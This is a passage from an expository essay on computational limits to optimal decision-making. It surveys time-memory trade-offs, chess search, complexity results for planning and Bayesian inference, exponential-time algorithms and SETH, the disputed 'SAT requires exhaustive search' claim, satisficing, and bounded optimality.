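Nor do these methods make hard problems easy. If every program for a problem needs exponential time, so does Levin search.

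The factor also depends on the programming language. If a language already contains the main routines that a 100-bit program needs, the same program might take only 20 bits, and the factor would fall from 10^30 to about a million. Somebody has to know which routines to include, or discover them by solving earlier problems, and the computer has to store them.

### Trading memory for time

Storing useful routines is one way to trade memory for time. Hutter proved that a program close to the shortest possible can also be the fastest, up to the factor of 5 and the constants. In the long run, a longer program saves at most a fixed number of steps, but that number can be 10^309, so there is still good reason to store useful routines.

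A complete look-up table and an exhaustive search are the two extremes of this trade-off. In 1980 the cryptographer Martin Hellman found a useful method that lies between them. Suppose there are N = 2^60 possible keys, each 60 bits long, and a function f for which f(key) is easy to compute but the key is hard to recover from the result. To prepare for recovering keys, Hellman's method follows chains of them.

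1. Pick a key at random, apply f, treat the result as a new key, and repeat this 2^20 times.
2. Store only the first and last keys of the chain.
3. Make 2^20 such chains. Then make 2^20 tables of this kind, each with a slightly altered version of f, because chains that use the same function tend to run into each other.

To recover a key from its scrambled form, the method continues the chain from that point until it reaches a stored last key. It then goes back to the first key of that chain and works forward to the key it wants. This takes at most about 2^20 steps in each of the 2^20 tables, or T = 2^40 steps in all. The tables contain M = 2^40 chains. Other choices of chain length give other combinations, which satisfy

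T × M² = N².

| Method | Stored entries | Steps per key | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | 2^60 | 1 | almost none |
| Hellman's method | 2^40 | 2^40 | 18 minutes |
| Exhaustive search | almost none | 2^60 | 36 years |

With two 60-bit keys per chain, Hellman's tables take up about 16 terabytes, while a complete table would take up over 8 million terabytes. Preparing either takes about 2^60 steps, which is worthwhile only if there are many keys to recover. Hellman's method can also miss some keys because the chains overlap. T and M still grow exponentially with key length. If they are equal, adding three bits to the key multiplies both by four.

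A recent paper puts such exchanges into a general framework. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines *work-bounded complexity* as the length of the shortest extra input that lets a given system reach a target within a given amount of work. For a system that searches for an n-bit code and may make at most w tests, this is

n − ⌊log₂ w⌋ bits,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a 40-bit code, the system needs no hint if it can make 2^40 tests, 20 bits if it can make 2^20, and the whole code if it can make only one. Each bit of the hint halves the work. Sunehag notes that the figures describe this particular procedure and that another might solve the same task faster.

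Sometimes a little information saves a great deal of work. In one of Sunehag's examples, each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, and at every step a cell becomes 1 if it differed from its right-hand neighbour and 0 otherwise. Computing a cell's value after 1,024 steps in the obvious way takes 524,800 updates. When the number of steps is a power of two, as 1,024 is, the contributions from the cells in between cancel out, so a program can just compare the cell's initial value with that of the cell 1,024 places to the right. A program that uses this shortcut neither stores the answers nor works through every step, and its length is the same for every power of two.

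This is a problem for premise 4. It also shows why a process that seems to need step-by-step simulation may not need it. Someone still has to find the shortcut, which Sunehag treats as a separate task that requires its own resources.

### Chess

Chess programs have used almost the whole range from look-up tables to search. Endgame tables, at one end, record the results of perfect play. A short program can generate them from the rules, but only with a very large amount of computing. By 2018 the tables covered all positions with up to seven pieces, except those with castling rights. These roughly 424 trillion positions take up about 18 terabytes. Chess has on the order of 10^44 positions, so nobody can extend the tables to the complete game.

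Tree search, which works through possible moves and replies, is at the other end. Legg and Hutter cite chess as a demanding mental task that turned out to be largely a matter of brute-force search. If each position has 35 moves, there are about 2.8 × 10^15 ways to continue for ten moves, counting both players. But once one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative, the program can skip the other replies. If it examines moves in the best order, it has to evaluate only about 105 million final positions to get the same result. So even here, practical programs rely on more than brute force. They also have to estimate who is ahead when they stop searching, because they can't search to the end of most games.

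In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that a chess program can do much of its search in advance. They trained a neural network with 270 million parameters on about 15 billion move values calculated by Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without looking ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans.

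The network is too small to store its training data as a look-up table. At 32 bits per parameter, it holds less than one bit for each of the 15 billion values. But Stockfish had spent about a twentieth of a second computing each value, or some 24 years in total. Much of the computation was therefore done in preparing the training data instead of during the game.

Later in 2024, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported that a network with a better representation of the board could match this strength with about a thirtieth of the computation. That year, John Schultz and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, found that language models trained on board games became considerably stronger when they could search as well. Sunehag describes chess engines that combine trained parameters, opening books of previously analysed moves, search, and endgame tables, which are the only one of these components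 that guarantees perfect play.

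## How hard optimal decisions are when the environment is known

Suppose an agent has a complete and correct description of its environment, like the wiring diagram of the lock in the first section. It has nothing left to learn, so only the amount of computation required can stop it from acting optimally. Premise 5 implies that this amount is exponential. Complexity theorists have studied many decision problems of this kind and found that some are easy, some are probably hard, and some can't be solved by any algorithm.

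### When the agent sees the current state

A Markov decision process is an environment with a fixed list of states. In each round the agent sees the current state and picks an action. The reward and the probability of each possible next state depend only on that state and action. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4^100 ways to assign an action to every state, or about 1.6 × 10^60, which is too many to try them all.

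An agent that wants the highest expected total reward can work backwards from the last round instead. In that round, it should take the action with the highest immediate reward. Once it knows V_{t+1}(s′), the best expected total from state s′ in round t + 1 onwards, it can compute the best total one round earlier:

V_t(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)].

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. For 100 rounds, this takes 100 × 100 × 4 × 100 = 4 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in less than a second. The method, dynamic programming, is fast because all histories that lead to the same state in the same round can share one answer, so it doesn't have to store an answer for every history or try every policy.

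Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P. Theorists believe that splitting such problems among many processors cannot dramatically speed up solving them, but a single processor can still solve them in polynomial time.

But the running time is polynomial in the number of states, and a short description can cover a huge number of them. A robot that keeps track of 40 yes-or-no facts has 2^40 possible states, or about 1.1 trillion. Its designers would describe the environment by listing the facts and how each action changes them. In 1997 Michael Littman proved that deciding whether a policy can reach a goal with a given probability is EXPTIME-complete for environments described this way, even if the agent sees every fact. If the agent has only polynomially many steps to reach the goal, the problem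 is PSPACE-complete.

Chess is hard for a similar reason, since even a small board has an enormous number of positions. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem, whether or not P equals NP. But the proof relies on games that can last exponentially many moves, so it leaves out the rule that lets players claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. It also doesn't show how hard ordinary chess is, because the theorem is only about how the difficulty grows with board size, and an 8 × 8 board has a fixed number of positions.

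### How a formula becomes a decision problem

Agents often can't see the whole state. For example, a doctor sees symptoms and test results but not the disease. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy in such a partially observable environment is PSPACE-complete if the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the size of the environment's description.

The proof turns logical formulas into decision problems. Roughly, it starts with n switches and a list of conditions, each of which is met when at least one of a few switches is in a specified position.

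1. An inspector secretly picks one condition at random.
2. The switches come up in a fixed order. The agent sets some of them, and fair coins set the others while the agent watches.
3. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the inspector's condition holds, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the agent sets switch A, then a coin sets B, then the agent sets C. The conditions are "A on or B on", "C on or B off" and "C off or B on". The agent is certain to get the reward if it turns A on and then sets C to match B. But if it has to set C before the coin toss, C will differ from B half the time. One of the three conditions then fails, and the inspector has picked that one with probability 1/3. The best expected reward falls to 1 − ½ × ⅓ = 5/6.

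The agent doesn't know which condition the inspector picked, so it can guarantee the reward only if it can meet *all* the conditions however the coins land. In the example, this means there is a position for A such that, for every position of B, there is a position for C that meets all the conditions. Deciding whether a statement of this form is true is like deciding whether White can force a win in a game of limited length, and every problem in PSPACE translates into such a statement. A fast method for computing optimal policies would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

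The translation doesn't make the problem much longer. The environment's state consists only of the inspector's condition, the next switch, and whether the condition already holds, so 100 switches and 400 conditions give about 80,000 states. If the inspector announced the condition, dynamic programming would easily find the best policy. The agent has a perfect description of how the environment works, so the difficulty comes entirely from not being able to see the condition.

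If the agent sets all the switches itself, it has nothing to observe and must find one setting that meets every condition. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning without observations is NP-complete. They also showed that, even with unlimited preparation, an agent with partial observations probably cannot have an optimal policy that is both small and fast, which is the same kind of limit that universal plans face.

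With no limit on the number of rounds, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that this holds even for the simple question of whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. A longer plan might always do slightly better, and there is no general test for when to stop looking. Exhaustive search therefore can't solve the problem in general, however long it runs, although an agent that discounts future rewards can still compute a nearly optimal policy.

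### Beliefs and agent design

An agent with partial observations also has to work out how likely each hidden state is. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which variables directly influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. The switches-and-lamp problem shows why. If a fair coin sets each of the n switches, the probability that the lamp lights is

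(number of settings that light it) / 2^n.

Anyone who can compute this probability exactly can tell whether any setting works, and also how many do.

In 2000, Michael Wooldridge studied how hard it is for a designer to determine whether any agent is certain to succeed at a given task in a given environment. In his model, the environment can respond to the whole history, and the number of rounds is limited. He proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, whether the task is to reach a goal state or to stay out of bad states.

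The difficulty depends on the criterion for success. Wooldridge and Paul Dunne later showed that the problem is NP-complete if the agent only needs some chance of reaching the goal. A single successful sequence of actions and responses is then a short proof that such an agent exists. Guaranteeing success requires a good reply to every response the environment might give. The problem remains PSPACE-complete if the agent must reach a goal and avoid bad states along the way.

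The table shows which of these results rule out a polynomial-time method, and on what assumption.

| Problem | Exact result | Is a polynomial-time method ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with visible, listed states | P-complete | No, one exists |
| Planning without observations, limited rounds | NP-complete | If P ≠ NP |
| Exact probabilities in Bayesian networks | NP-hard | If P ≠ NP |
| Planning with partial observations, limited rounds | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
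| Designing an agent that is certain to succeed | PSPACE-complete | If P ≠ PSPACE |
| Chess on an n × n board | EXPTIME-complete | Yes, proved |
| Planning with partial observations, unlimited rounds | Undecidable | Yes, proved |

P ≠ PSPACE is the safer of the two conjectures because P ≠ NP implies it, but it could be true even if P = NP. Neither conjecture implies that a problem needs exponential time, which premise 5 requires. Of the problems here that an algorithm can solve, only the EXPTIME-complete ones have a proven exponential lower bound.

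### Exponential methods that beat brute force

Exponential time also differs from exhaustive search. A salesman seeking the shortest round trip through 20 cities has 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10^16. Checking them all at a billion per second would take nearly two years.

In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method, which Richard Bellman found independently. For each set of cities and each city in that set, it stores the length of the shortest path that starts at home, visits the whole set and ends at that city. It begins with sets of one city and uses those results for sets of two, and so on. This takes about n² × 2^n steps, or 4 × 10^8 for 20 cities, which take less than half a second at the same speed.

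The method saves time because many partial routes leave the same problem to solve. Someone now in Vienna who has already visited Paris and Rome faces the same choices whichever came first, so only the shorter path to Vienna matters. This is true of every instance, however irregular the distances are.

The growth is still exponential. With 40 cities, the method needs about 1.8 × 10^15 steps, which take 20 days, and has to store tens of trillions of lengths. But brute force would be infeasible, because it would have to check about 10^46 routes.

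Researchers have made similar progress on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of up to three named switch positions. A simple improvement on trying all 2^n settings is to take three switches from one condition and skip the one of their eight settings that violates it. Uwe Schöning's method, published in 1999, starts from a random setting, repeatedly picks a violated condition and flips one of its switches at random. If it hasn't succeeded after a while, it starts again. At least one switch in a violated condition differs from its position in any given solution, so each flip has at least a one in three chance of moving closer to that solution.

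| Method | Growth | Value for 100 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Try every setting | 2^n | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Skip one setting in eight | 1.913^n | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| Schöning's random walk | 1.334^n | 3.1 × 10^12 |
| PPSZ | 1.307^n | 4.3 × 10^11 |

The figures leave out polynomial factors, which can be large for PPSZ. This algorithm, named after its inventors Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane, goes through the switches in random order. It sets a switch by coin toss unless a small group of conditions already determines its position. A run that needs G coin tosses finds a given solution with probability 2^(−G), so each switch that the conditions determine doubles the chance of success. When there is exactly one solution, the conditions determine at least about 61% of the switches on average. With 100 switches, that leaves at most about 38.6 coin tosses on average, so about 2^38.6 runs should be enough.

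The algorithm may be faster than this, since its true growth rate is unknown. *PPSZ is better than you think* (Scheder, 2024) proved that the standard analysis underestimates it. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026), a preprint, slightly improves the bounds for the same algorithm, to 1.306969598^n for lists with a single solution and 1.307031578^n in general. The improvement is so small that the general bound is half that of the original analysis only once there are about 2.7 million switches.

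### Games against an opponent and against chance

Sequential decisions also allow shortcuts. Suppose two players alternate for n moves with two options each, and the game ends in a win or a loss. Brute force checks all 2^n possible endings. But a player who has found one winning move doesn't need to examine the other. Marc Snir showed in 1985 that a method which examines the moves in random order and stops once it finds a winning one needs only about 2^(0.753n) endings. For 40 moves, that is about 1.2 billion instead of 1.1 trillion. Michael Saks and Avi Wigderson proved that no method that relies only on looking up endings can do better.

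Chance makes this shortcut less useful. In a game against nature, a player's opponent is a series of fair coins, and the payoff is a number between 0 and 1. The value of the game under the best play is

max_{w_1} E_{r_1} … max_{w_k} E_{r_k} F(w_1, r_1, …, w_k, r_k),

where the w's are the player's moves, the r's are the coin tosses, E is the average over a toss and F is the payoff. An average depends on both of its branches, so the player can't ignore one after seeing the other.

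*An Improved Exponential-Time Approximation Algorithm for Fully-Alternating Games Against Nature* (Drucker, 2020) nevertheless gives an algorithm that saves an exponential factor. The algorithm looks up 2^((1−δ)n) payoffs, where n is the total number of moves and δ is a positive constant. It counts every other payoff as zero, so its estimate never exceeds the true value, and the expected shortfall becomes exponentially small as n grows. It can also choose near-optimal moves. But it needs exponential memory, and δ is tiny, though Drucker did not try to optimise it.

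It's unclear how much further Drucker's algorithm can be improved. He points out that a game may pay 1 only if the player's n/2 moves match a secret code, and 0 otherwise. The coin flips then don't matter and wrong guesses give no hints, so a method that only looks up payoffs needs about 2^(n/2) lookups, far fewer than his algorithm uses. He notes that nobody knows whether games against chance are easier or harder to evaluate than games against an opponent.

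### The conjecture that search is unavoidable

Faster algorithms for 3-SAT depend on short conditions. In k-SAT, each condition names up to k positions. Scheder notes that for large k, the best known methods all take about

2^(n(1 − c/k))

steps, where c is about 1.44 for Schöning's method and 1.64 for PPSZ. With k = 100, PPSZ reduces the exponent by less than 2%. Entirely different approaches to the problem have led to the same form.

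The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which goes back to work by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi around 2000, generalises this pattern to all algorithms:

For every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in O(2^((1−ε)n)) steps.

Under SETH, any fixed percentage saving in the exponent eventually fails as the conditions get longer. SETH is the precise conjecture closest to the idea that search is unavoidable, but it still allows some saving for each k, including the 1.307^n algorithm for 3-SAT. A stronger conjecture, the Super-Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, holds that the saving must shrink at least as fast as c/k.

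SETH implies the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some δ > 0, and ETH implies P ≠ NP. In *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) tell their students that they need to know the best techniques for solving these problems to understand why people believe ETH and SETH. This evidence is open to doubt, because somebody may find a new technique. In 2019, coauthor Ryan Williams put the probability that SETH is true at 25%, compared with 80% for P ≠ NP.

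Researchers still use SETH to work out which improvements to expect. For example, *New Algorithms for Parity-SAT and Its Bounded-Occurrence Versions* (Jain, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that under SETH, no algorithm can determine in (2 − ε)^n steps, for any ε > 0, whether a formula has an odd number of solutions. SETH also implies that Drucker's games need about 2^(n/2) steps when the player has a full description of the payoff rule, provided the rule can be complicated enough.

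Search has been proven unavoidable only for black boxes such as the silent lock. With N possible codes, any ordinary algorithm needs a number of tests proportional to N. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer needs only about (π/4)√N tests, and Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum method can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. For a 40-bit code, Grover's method needs about 820,000 tests instead of up to 1.1 trillion. The number of tests still grows exponentially, as 2^(n/2) for an n-bit code. The method also requires testing many codes in superposition, which is impossible with an ordinary door lock because it accepts only one code at a time.

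An algorithm can read a list of conditions and draw conclusions from it, as PPSZ does, which it couldn't do with a black box. The proof therefore doesn't apply to SAT, the version of the problem with no limit on the length of a condition.

### Xu and Zhou's claimed proof

In *SAT requires exhaustive search*, Xu and Zhou (2025) claim to have proved that no algorithm solves SAT with N switches in O(2^(cN)) steps for any constant c < 1. This would imply P ≠ NP, resolving one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. It would not establish SETH as stated above, because SETH limits the length of the conditions for each k.

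Xu and Zhou consider puzzles with n variables, each of which can take d values, and constraints that forbid certain combinations. Some of these puzzles have exactly one solution, and a small change to one constraint removes it. Others have no solution, but a similar change creates one. They suppose that some method solves all such puzzles in d^(cn) steps. They argue that the method can then try only about d^c of the d possible values for a chosen variable, and that the change may involve one of the values it leaves out. If so, the method is left with the same smaller puzzles before and after the change, although the correct answer is different.

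Xu and Zhou's argument assumes that every method works by fixing a variable and solving the smaller puzzles that remain. They state an assumption of this kind just before the lemma that their main theorem relies on, but the theorem is about all algorithms. In *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”*, published in the same journal, Allender and Williams (2026) call the assumption unwarranted and conclude that the argument "falls far short of a proof".

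The theorem also contradicts a known result. Allender (2025), in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*, points out that the theorem covers puzzles whose constraints each involve two variables, and that about twenty years earlier Williams had found an algorithm that solves these puzzles in about d^(0.8n) steps.

Suppose there are 30 variables with 10 possible values each. Williams's algorithm splits the variables into three groups of ten, so each group has 10^10 possible settings. No constraint involves more than two groups, so the algorithm can check in advance which pairs of settings are compatible. A solution is a set of three compatible settings, one from each group. A fast method for multiplying large tables of numbers finds such a set in about 10^24 steps, without fixing one variable and solving what remains. Brute-force search may have to try all 10^30 combinations.

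In their defence, Xu and Zhou objected that this algorithm uses exponential memory. Allender answered that their theorem sets no limit on memory.

*Evaluating the Claims of “SAT Requires Exhaustive Search”* (Chavrimootoo, He and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a flaw in the main theorems of an earlier version of the paper. *Further Explanations on “SAT Requires Exhaustive Search”* (Dong, Zhou and Xu, 2024) defended the work, citing misinterpretations of it. In *Updates!*, Aaronson called the published version "a nonsense paper" and its publication a breakdown of peer review.

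Xu is a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science*, though the paper states that he took no part in the decision to accept it. According to Allender, the editor-in-chief declined to retract the paper because he found no evidence of misconduct. Frontiers Journals' press release, *New framework shows brute-force search is inevitable for certain Boolean puzzles* (2025), presented the result as established and didn't mention the assumption about algorithms.

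Premise 4 has a similar gap, because it also assumes that no other kind of method exists. Allender illustrates the risk with linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a quantity under a set of linear constraints. By the 1970s, people had spent decades solving these problems with variants of a single technique, the simplex method, and every variant they had analysed could take more than polynomial time in the worst case. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan published a polynomial-time algorithm that worked in a completely different way, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the simplex results that the problem itself was intractable.

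## Satisficing, approximation and bounded optimality

Premise 2 requires an agent to act as well as possible, and most of the hardness results for known environments concern such agents. People rarely need the best option. A driver with 40 deliveries, for example, wants a short route and doesn't care whether a slightly shorter one exists. If accepting less than the best option always made problems easy, the argument would hardly matter for useful agents.

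### Aspiration levels and stopping rules

Economists have traditionally assumed that people work out the consequences of every option and choose the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people can do this in complex situations. He proposed that they use an aspiration level, the lowest outcome they consider satisfactory. They examine options one at a time and stop at the first that reaches this level. In 1956 he called this satisficing.

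An agent with a fixed aspiration level never stops searching if no option is satisfactory. Simon suggested that the level falls when satisfactory options are hard to find and rises when they are easy. The agent can also look for options it hadn't considered before, and Simon called agents "persistent" if they rely more on this.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 continuations. In a rough experiment with two positions, he looked for any line that led to a clear win, not necessarily the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 continuations. But he noted that this works only if a player can recognise a good share of the winning positions as winning.

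How well a simple stopping rule works also depends on the environment. Simon's 1956 paper describes an imaginary animal that wanders until it sees food, then goes straight to it. Suppose one place in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each place, and the animal sees three moves ahead. Each move then brings 1,000 new places into view, and the chance of seeing no food in 100 moves is about 1 in 22,000. If the animal sees only two moves ahead, the chance is 37%.

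An aspiration level can even be part of an optimal policy. Suppose somebody selling a house receives one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and has to accept the last one if they reject the first two. The last offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. A seller who does this after rejecting the first offer gets $16,250 on average, so on the first day they should accept anything above $16,250. This policy earns $16,953 on average, compared with $15,000 for always taking the first offer.

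Simon derived the general rule that each day's acceptance price should equal the expected sale price if the house doesn't sell that day. To apply this rule, the seller must know the probabilities of all future offers. He thought a seller without this information would start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in.

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) argue in *Satisficing* that a simple rule like satisficing can do better than a complicated one when an agent doesn't know all the options, outcomes and probabilities, or when computing the best choice is intractable. When the agent has this knowledge and can compute the best choice, satisficing usually does worse than optimising.

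In 1996, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule for guessing which of two German cities is larger. The rule checks one clue at a time, such as whether a city has a top football team, and stops at the first clue that distinguishes the two. It did at least as well as more complicated statistical methods. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, points out that a simple rule can be expected to outperform a more complicated one only if it draws better inferences or contains better information about the environment. The choice and order of the clues in the city rule already contain knowledge about cities.

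### What random sampling can guarantee

Suppose an agent can draw options at random from a set and tell which of the drawn options is best. Each draw misses the top 1% with probability 0.99, so n independent draws all miss it with probability 0.99^n. For n = 299, this is just under 5%. The best of 299 draws therefore has just over a 95% chance of being in the top 1%, whether the set contains a thousand options or 2^1000.

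More generally, an agent that wants an option from the top fraction q, with a chance of failure of at most δ, needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − q))

draws, or roughly (1/q) × ln(1/δ) when q is small. For the top millionth and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 3 million draws. The size of the set doesn't appear in the formula, and the guarantee requires no structure. So even if premise 3 is true, premise 5 is false for an agent that only wants to be in the top 1%.

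However, being in the top 1% guarantees an option's rank, not its value. If the options' values are evenly spread between 0 and 100, the best of 299 draws is worth 99.7 on average. But if only one of a billion options has any value, the top 1% contains ten million options and all but one are worthless. The 299 draws then have about a 1 in 3.3 million chance of finding the valuable one, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3 billion draws.

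How long it takes to find a satisfactory option by random search depends on how common such options are, and they can become exponentially rarer as problems grow. If a plan has 40 steps and half of the choices at each step are good enough, only about one plan in 1.1 trillion is good enough throughout. An agent therefore needs about 1.1 trillion random attempts on average, unless it can judge each step separately, as with the clicking lock.

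### When a good answer is as hard as the best one

An agent with a full description of its problem can do more than sample, but lowering the standard doesn't always help it. In MAX-3SAT, a version of 3-SAT, the aim is to meet as many conditions as possible, where each condition names exactly three switches. If coin tosses set the switches, a condition fails only when all three of its switches are set the wrong way, which has a probability of 1/8. A random setting therefore meets 7/8 of the conditions on average, for any list of conditions.

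A fast algorithm can guarantee this fraction. It takes the switches one by one and calculates, for each of a switch's two positions, how many conditions would hold on average if coin flips set the remaining switches. It then chooses the position with the higher average. The average never falls, so the final setting meets at least 875 of 1,000 conditions.

Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for lists where some setting meets every condition. His proof translates any problem in NP into a list of conditions. If the answer to the original problem is "yes", some setting meets all the conditions, and if it is "no", no setting meets more than, say, 87.6% of them. A method that always reaches 88% when all the conditions can be met would therefore answer the original problem. Lowering an agent's standard from 100% to 88% still leaves it with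 an NP-hard problem, although 87.5% is easy to guarantee.

Other problems become easier more gradually. For the travelling salesman, it depends on the distances.

- If the distances can be any numbers at all, guaranteeing a route within any fixed multiple of the shortest is NP-hard. For example, let the distance between two cities be 1 if a road connects them and astronomically large if not. A method whose routes are never more than a thousand times too long must then find a round trip by road whenever one exists, and this is already NP-hard.
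- If a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest.
- If the cities lie on a flat map and the salesman travels in straight lines, polynomial-time methods can come within any fixed percentage of the shortest route, though they take much longer as the percentage shrinks.

Finding the shortest route is NP-hard in all three cases, so this hardness alone doesn't show how much an agent would gain by accepting a slightly longer route.

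### Approximate beliefs

Agents with partial observations need to estimate conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another has occurred. Even rough estimates can be hard to compute in Bayesian networks. Always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any smaller fixed error is NP-hard.

The switches-and-lamp problem illustrates the difficulty. Suppose fair coins set all n switches and we toss one extra coin. If it lands heads, an alarm sounds when the lamp is on. If it lands tails, the alarm sounds only when all the switches are off and ten further coins land heads. Now suppose we hear the alarm and want to know the probability that the extra coin landed heads. If k settings light the lamp, the probability is

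k / (k + 1/1024).

This is 0 if no setting works and more than 0.999 if at least one does. So we could work out whether the lamp can light even from an estimate that is off by as much as 0.49.

Simulating the coins doesn't solve the problem, because the alarm hardly ever sounds. With 40 switches and one working setting, it sounds on average once in about 2.2 trillion runs. But when we have no evidence, 10,000 runs are usually enough to estimate how often the lamp lights to within one percentage point.

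Many psychologists describe the mind as using Bayesian inference. When critics object that this is intractable, a common reply is that the mind only approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) argues that this reply is insufficient. Its example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation, which is the most likely combination of true and false hypotheses given the observations. This problem is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest possible.

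Satisficing doesn't remove the difficulty either. Kwisthout and colleagues cite a proof by Solomon Shimony that finding an explanation with probability at least q is NP-hard for every q between 0 and 1. The threshold q is an aspiration level in Simon's sense, and lowering it from 90% to 1% leaves the problem NP-hard.

Kwisthout and colleagues accept that minds approximate and that approximate algorithms often work well. They think these algorithms work on restricted kinds of input, and that a theory of the mind should specify the restrictions. For example, exact inference is tractable in networks that are close enough to a branching tree without loops, so tractability there doesn't depend on approximation. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that researchers know less about which restrictions make approximate inference tractable.

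### Approximate plans

Planning with partial observations is also hard to approximate. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, asked for a policy whose value V satisfies

(V_best − V) / V_best ≤ ε,

where V_best is the highest possible value and ε is below 1. With ε = 0.99, a policy needs to achieve only 1% of the best value. They showed that even for a limited number of rounds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such a policy unless P = PSPACE. If the agent observes nothing at all, the same is true unless P = NP.

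The inspector example from the previous section shows why this holds without observations. Suppose the agent sets all the switches, and the inspector secretly picks one of 400 conditions and gives a reward of 1 if it holds. Even if no setting meets all the conditions, the agent might still meet 399 of them and get an expected reward of 399/400, close to the maximum of 1.

Suppose they repeat this 3,000 times, and the inspector rewards the agent only if it passes every time. If a perfect setting exists, meaning one that meets all 400 conditions, the agent can use it each time and be certain of the reward. If the agent never uses a perfect setting, its chance of success is at most (399/400)^3000, or about 1 in 1,800. So when a perfect setting exists, any policy that achieves at least 1% of the best value must use one at least once. Anyone can find it by checking the policy's 3,000 settings,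 so a fast way to find such policies would solve an NP-hard problem.

Lusena and colleagues also considered policies that depend only on the current observation. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a policy with an above-average value. The best of 299 random policies is probably in the top 1%, but it can still be below average, because a few excellent policies can raise the average above the value of nearly all the others.

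One of these results doesn't depend on any conjecture. If the agent can see the whole state but a short description of the environment covers a huge number of states, coming within a fixed amount of the best value is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee it.

These are worst-case results, and Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms can be both fast and close to optimal on many problems. But the results mean that weakening premise 2 from "the best" to "within a fixed percentage of the best" doesn't defeat the argument.

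### The best program for a given machine

Another way to weaken premise 2 is to compare an agent only with programs that its own machine can run. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, developed this idea in 1995. They define a perfectly rational agent as one whose policy is

f_opt = arg max_f V(f, E),

where f ranges over all policies and V(f, E) is the policy's average value over a set of environments E with given probabilities. A bounded-optimal agent instead runs the program

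l_opt = arg max_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E),

where L_M is the set of all programs that machine M can run and V(l, M, E) is the average value of running l on M.

The definitions differ because computing takes time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would eventually find a perfect move, but it would lose on time. Its method finds the best move for each position but is not the best policy for a game with a clock.

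An agent could also choose how long to think about each decision. But that choice takes time too, so the agent would have to decide how long to spend on it, and so on. Das notes that researchers usually ignore this regress after the first step. Bounded optimality avoids the regress because its standard applies to the program as a whole, so individual computations don't need their own justification.

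A bounded-optimal program exists for every machine with finite memory, because such a machine can hold only a finite number of different programs. Each program has some average value in the given environments, and at least one program has the highest. For example, a machine with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits, or about 67 million, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

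Under this criterion, optimality is always attainable, even with limited time and memory, but the best attainable result can still be poor. If a machine has time for only 1,000 attempts at a silent 40-bit lock, even the best program has about a one-in-a-billion chance of opening it.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a simple agent that runs a sequence of decision procedures. When its time is up, the agent uses the answer from the best procedure that has finished. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, running only the 7-second procedure earns 0.21 on average, because it often doesn't finish. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one earns an average of 0.25, and no sequence does better. If the deadline were known to be exactly 8 seconds,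 the agent should run only the 7-second procedure.

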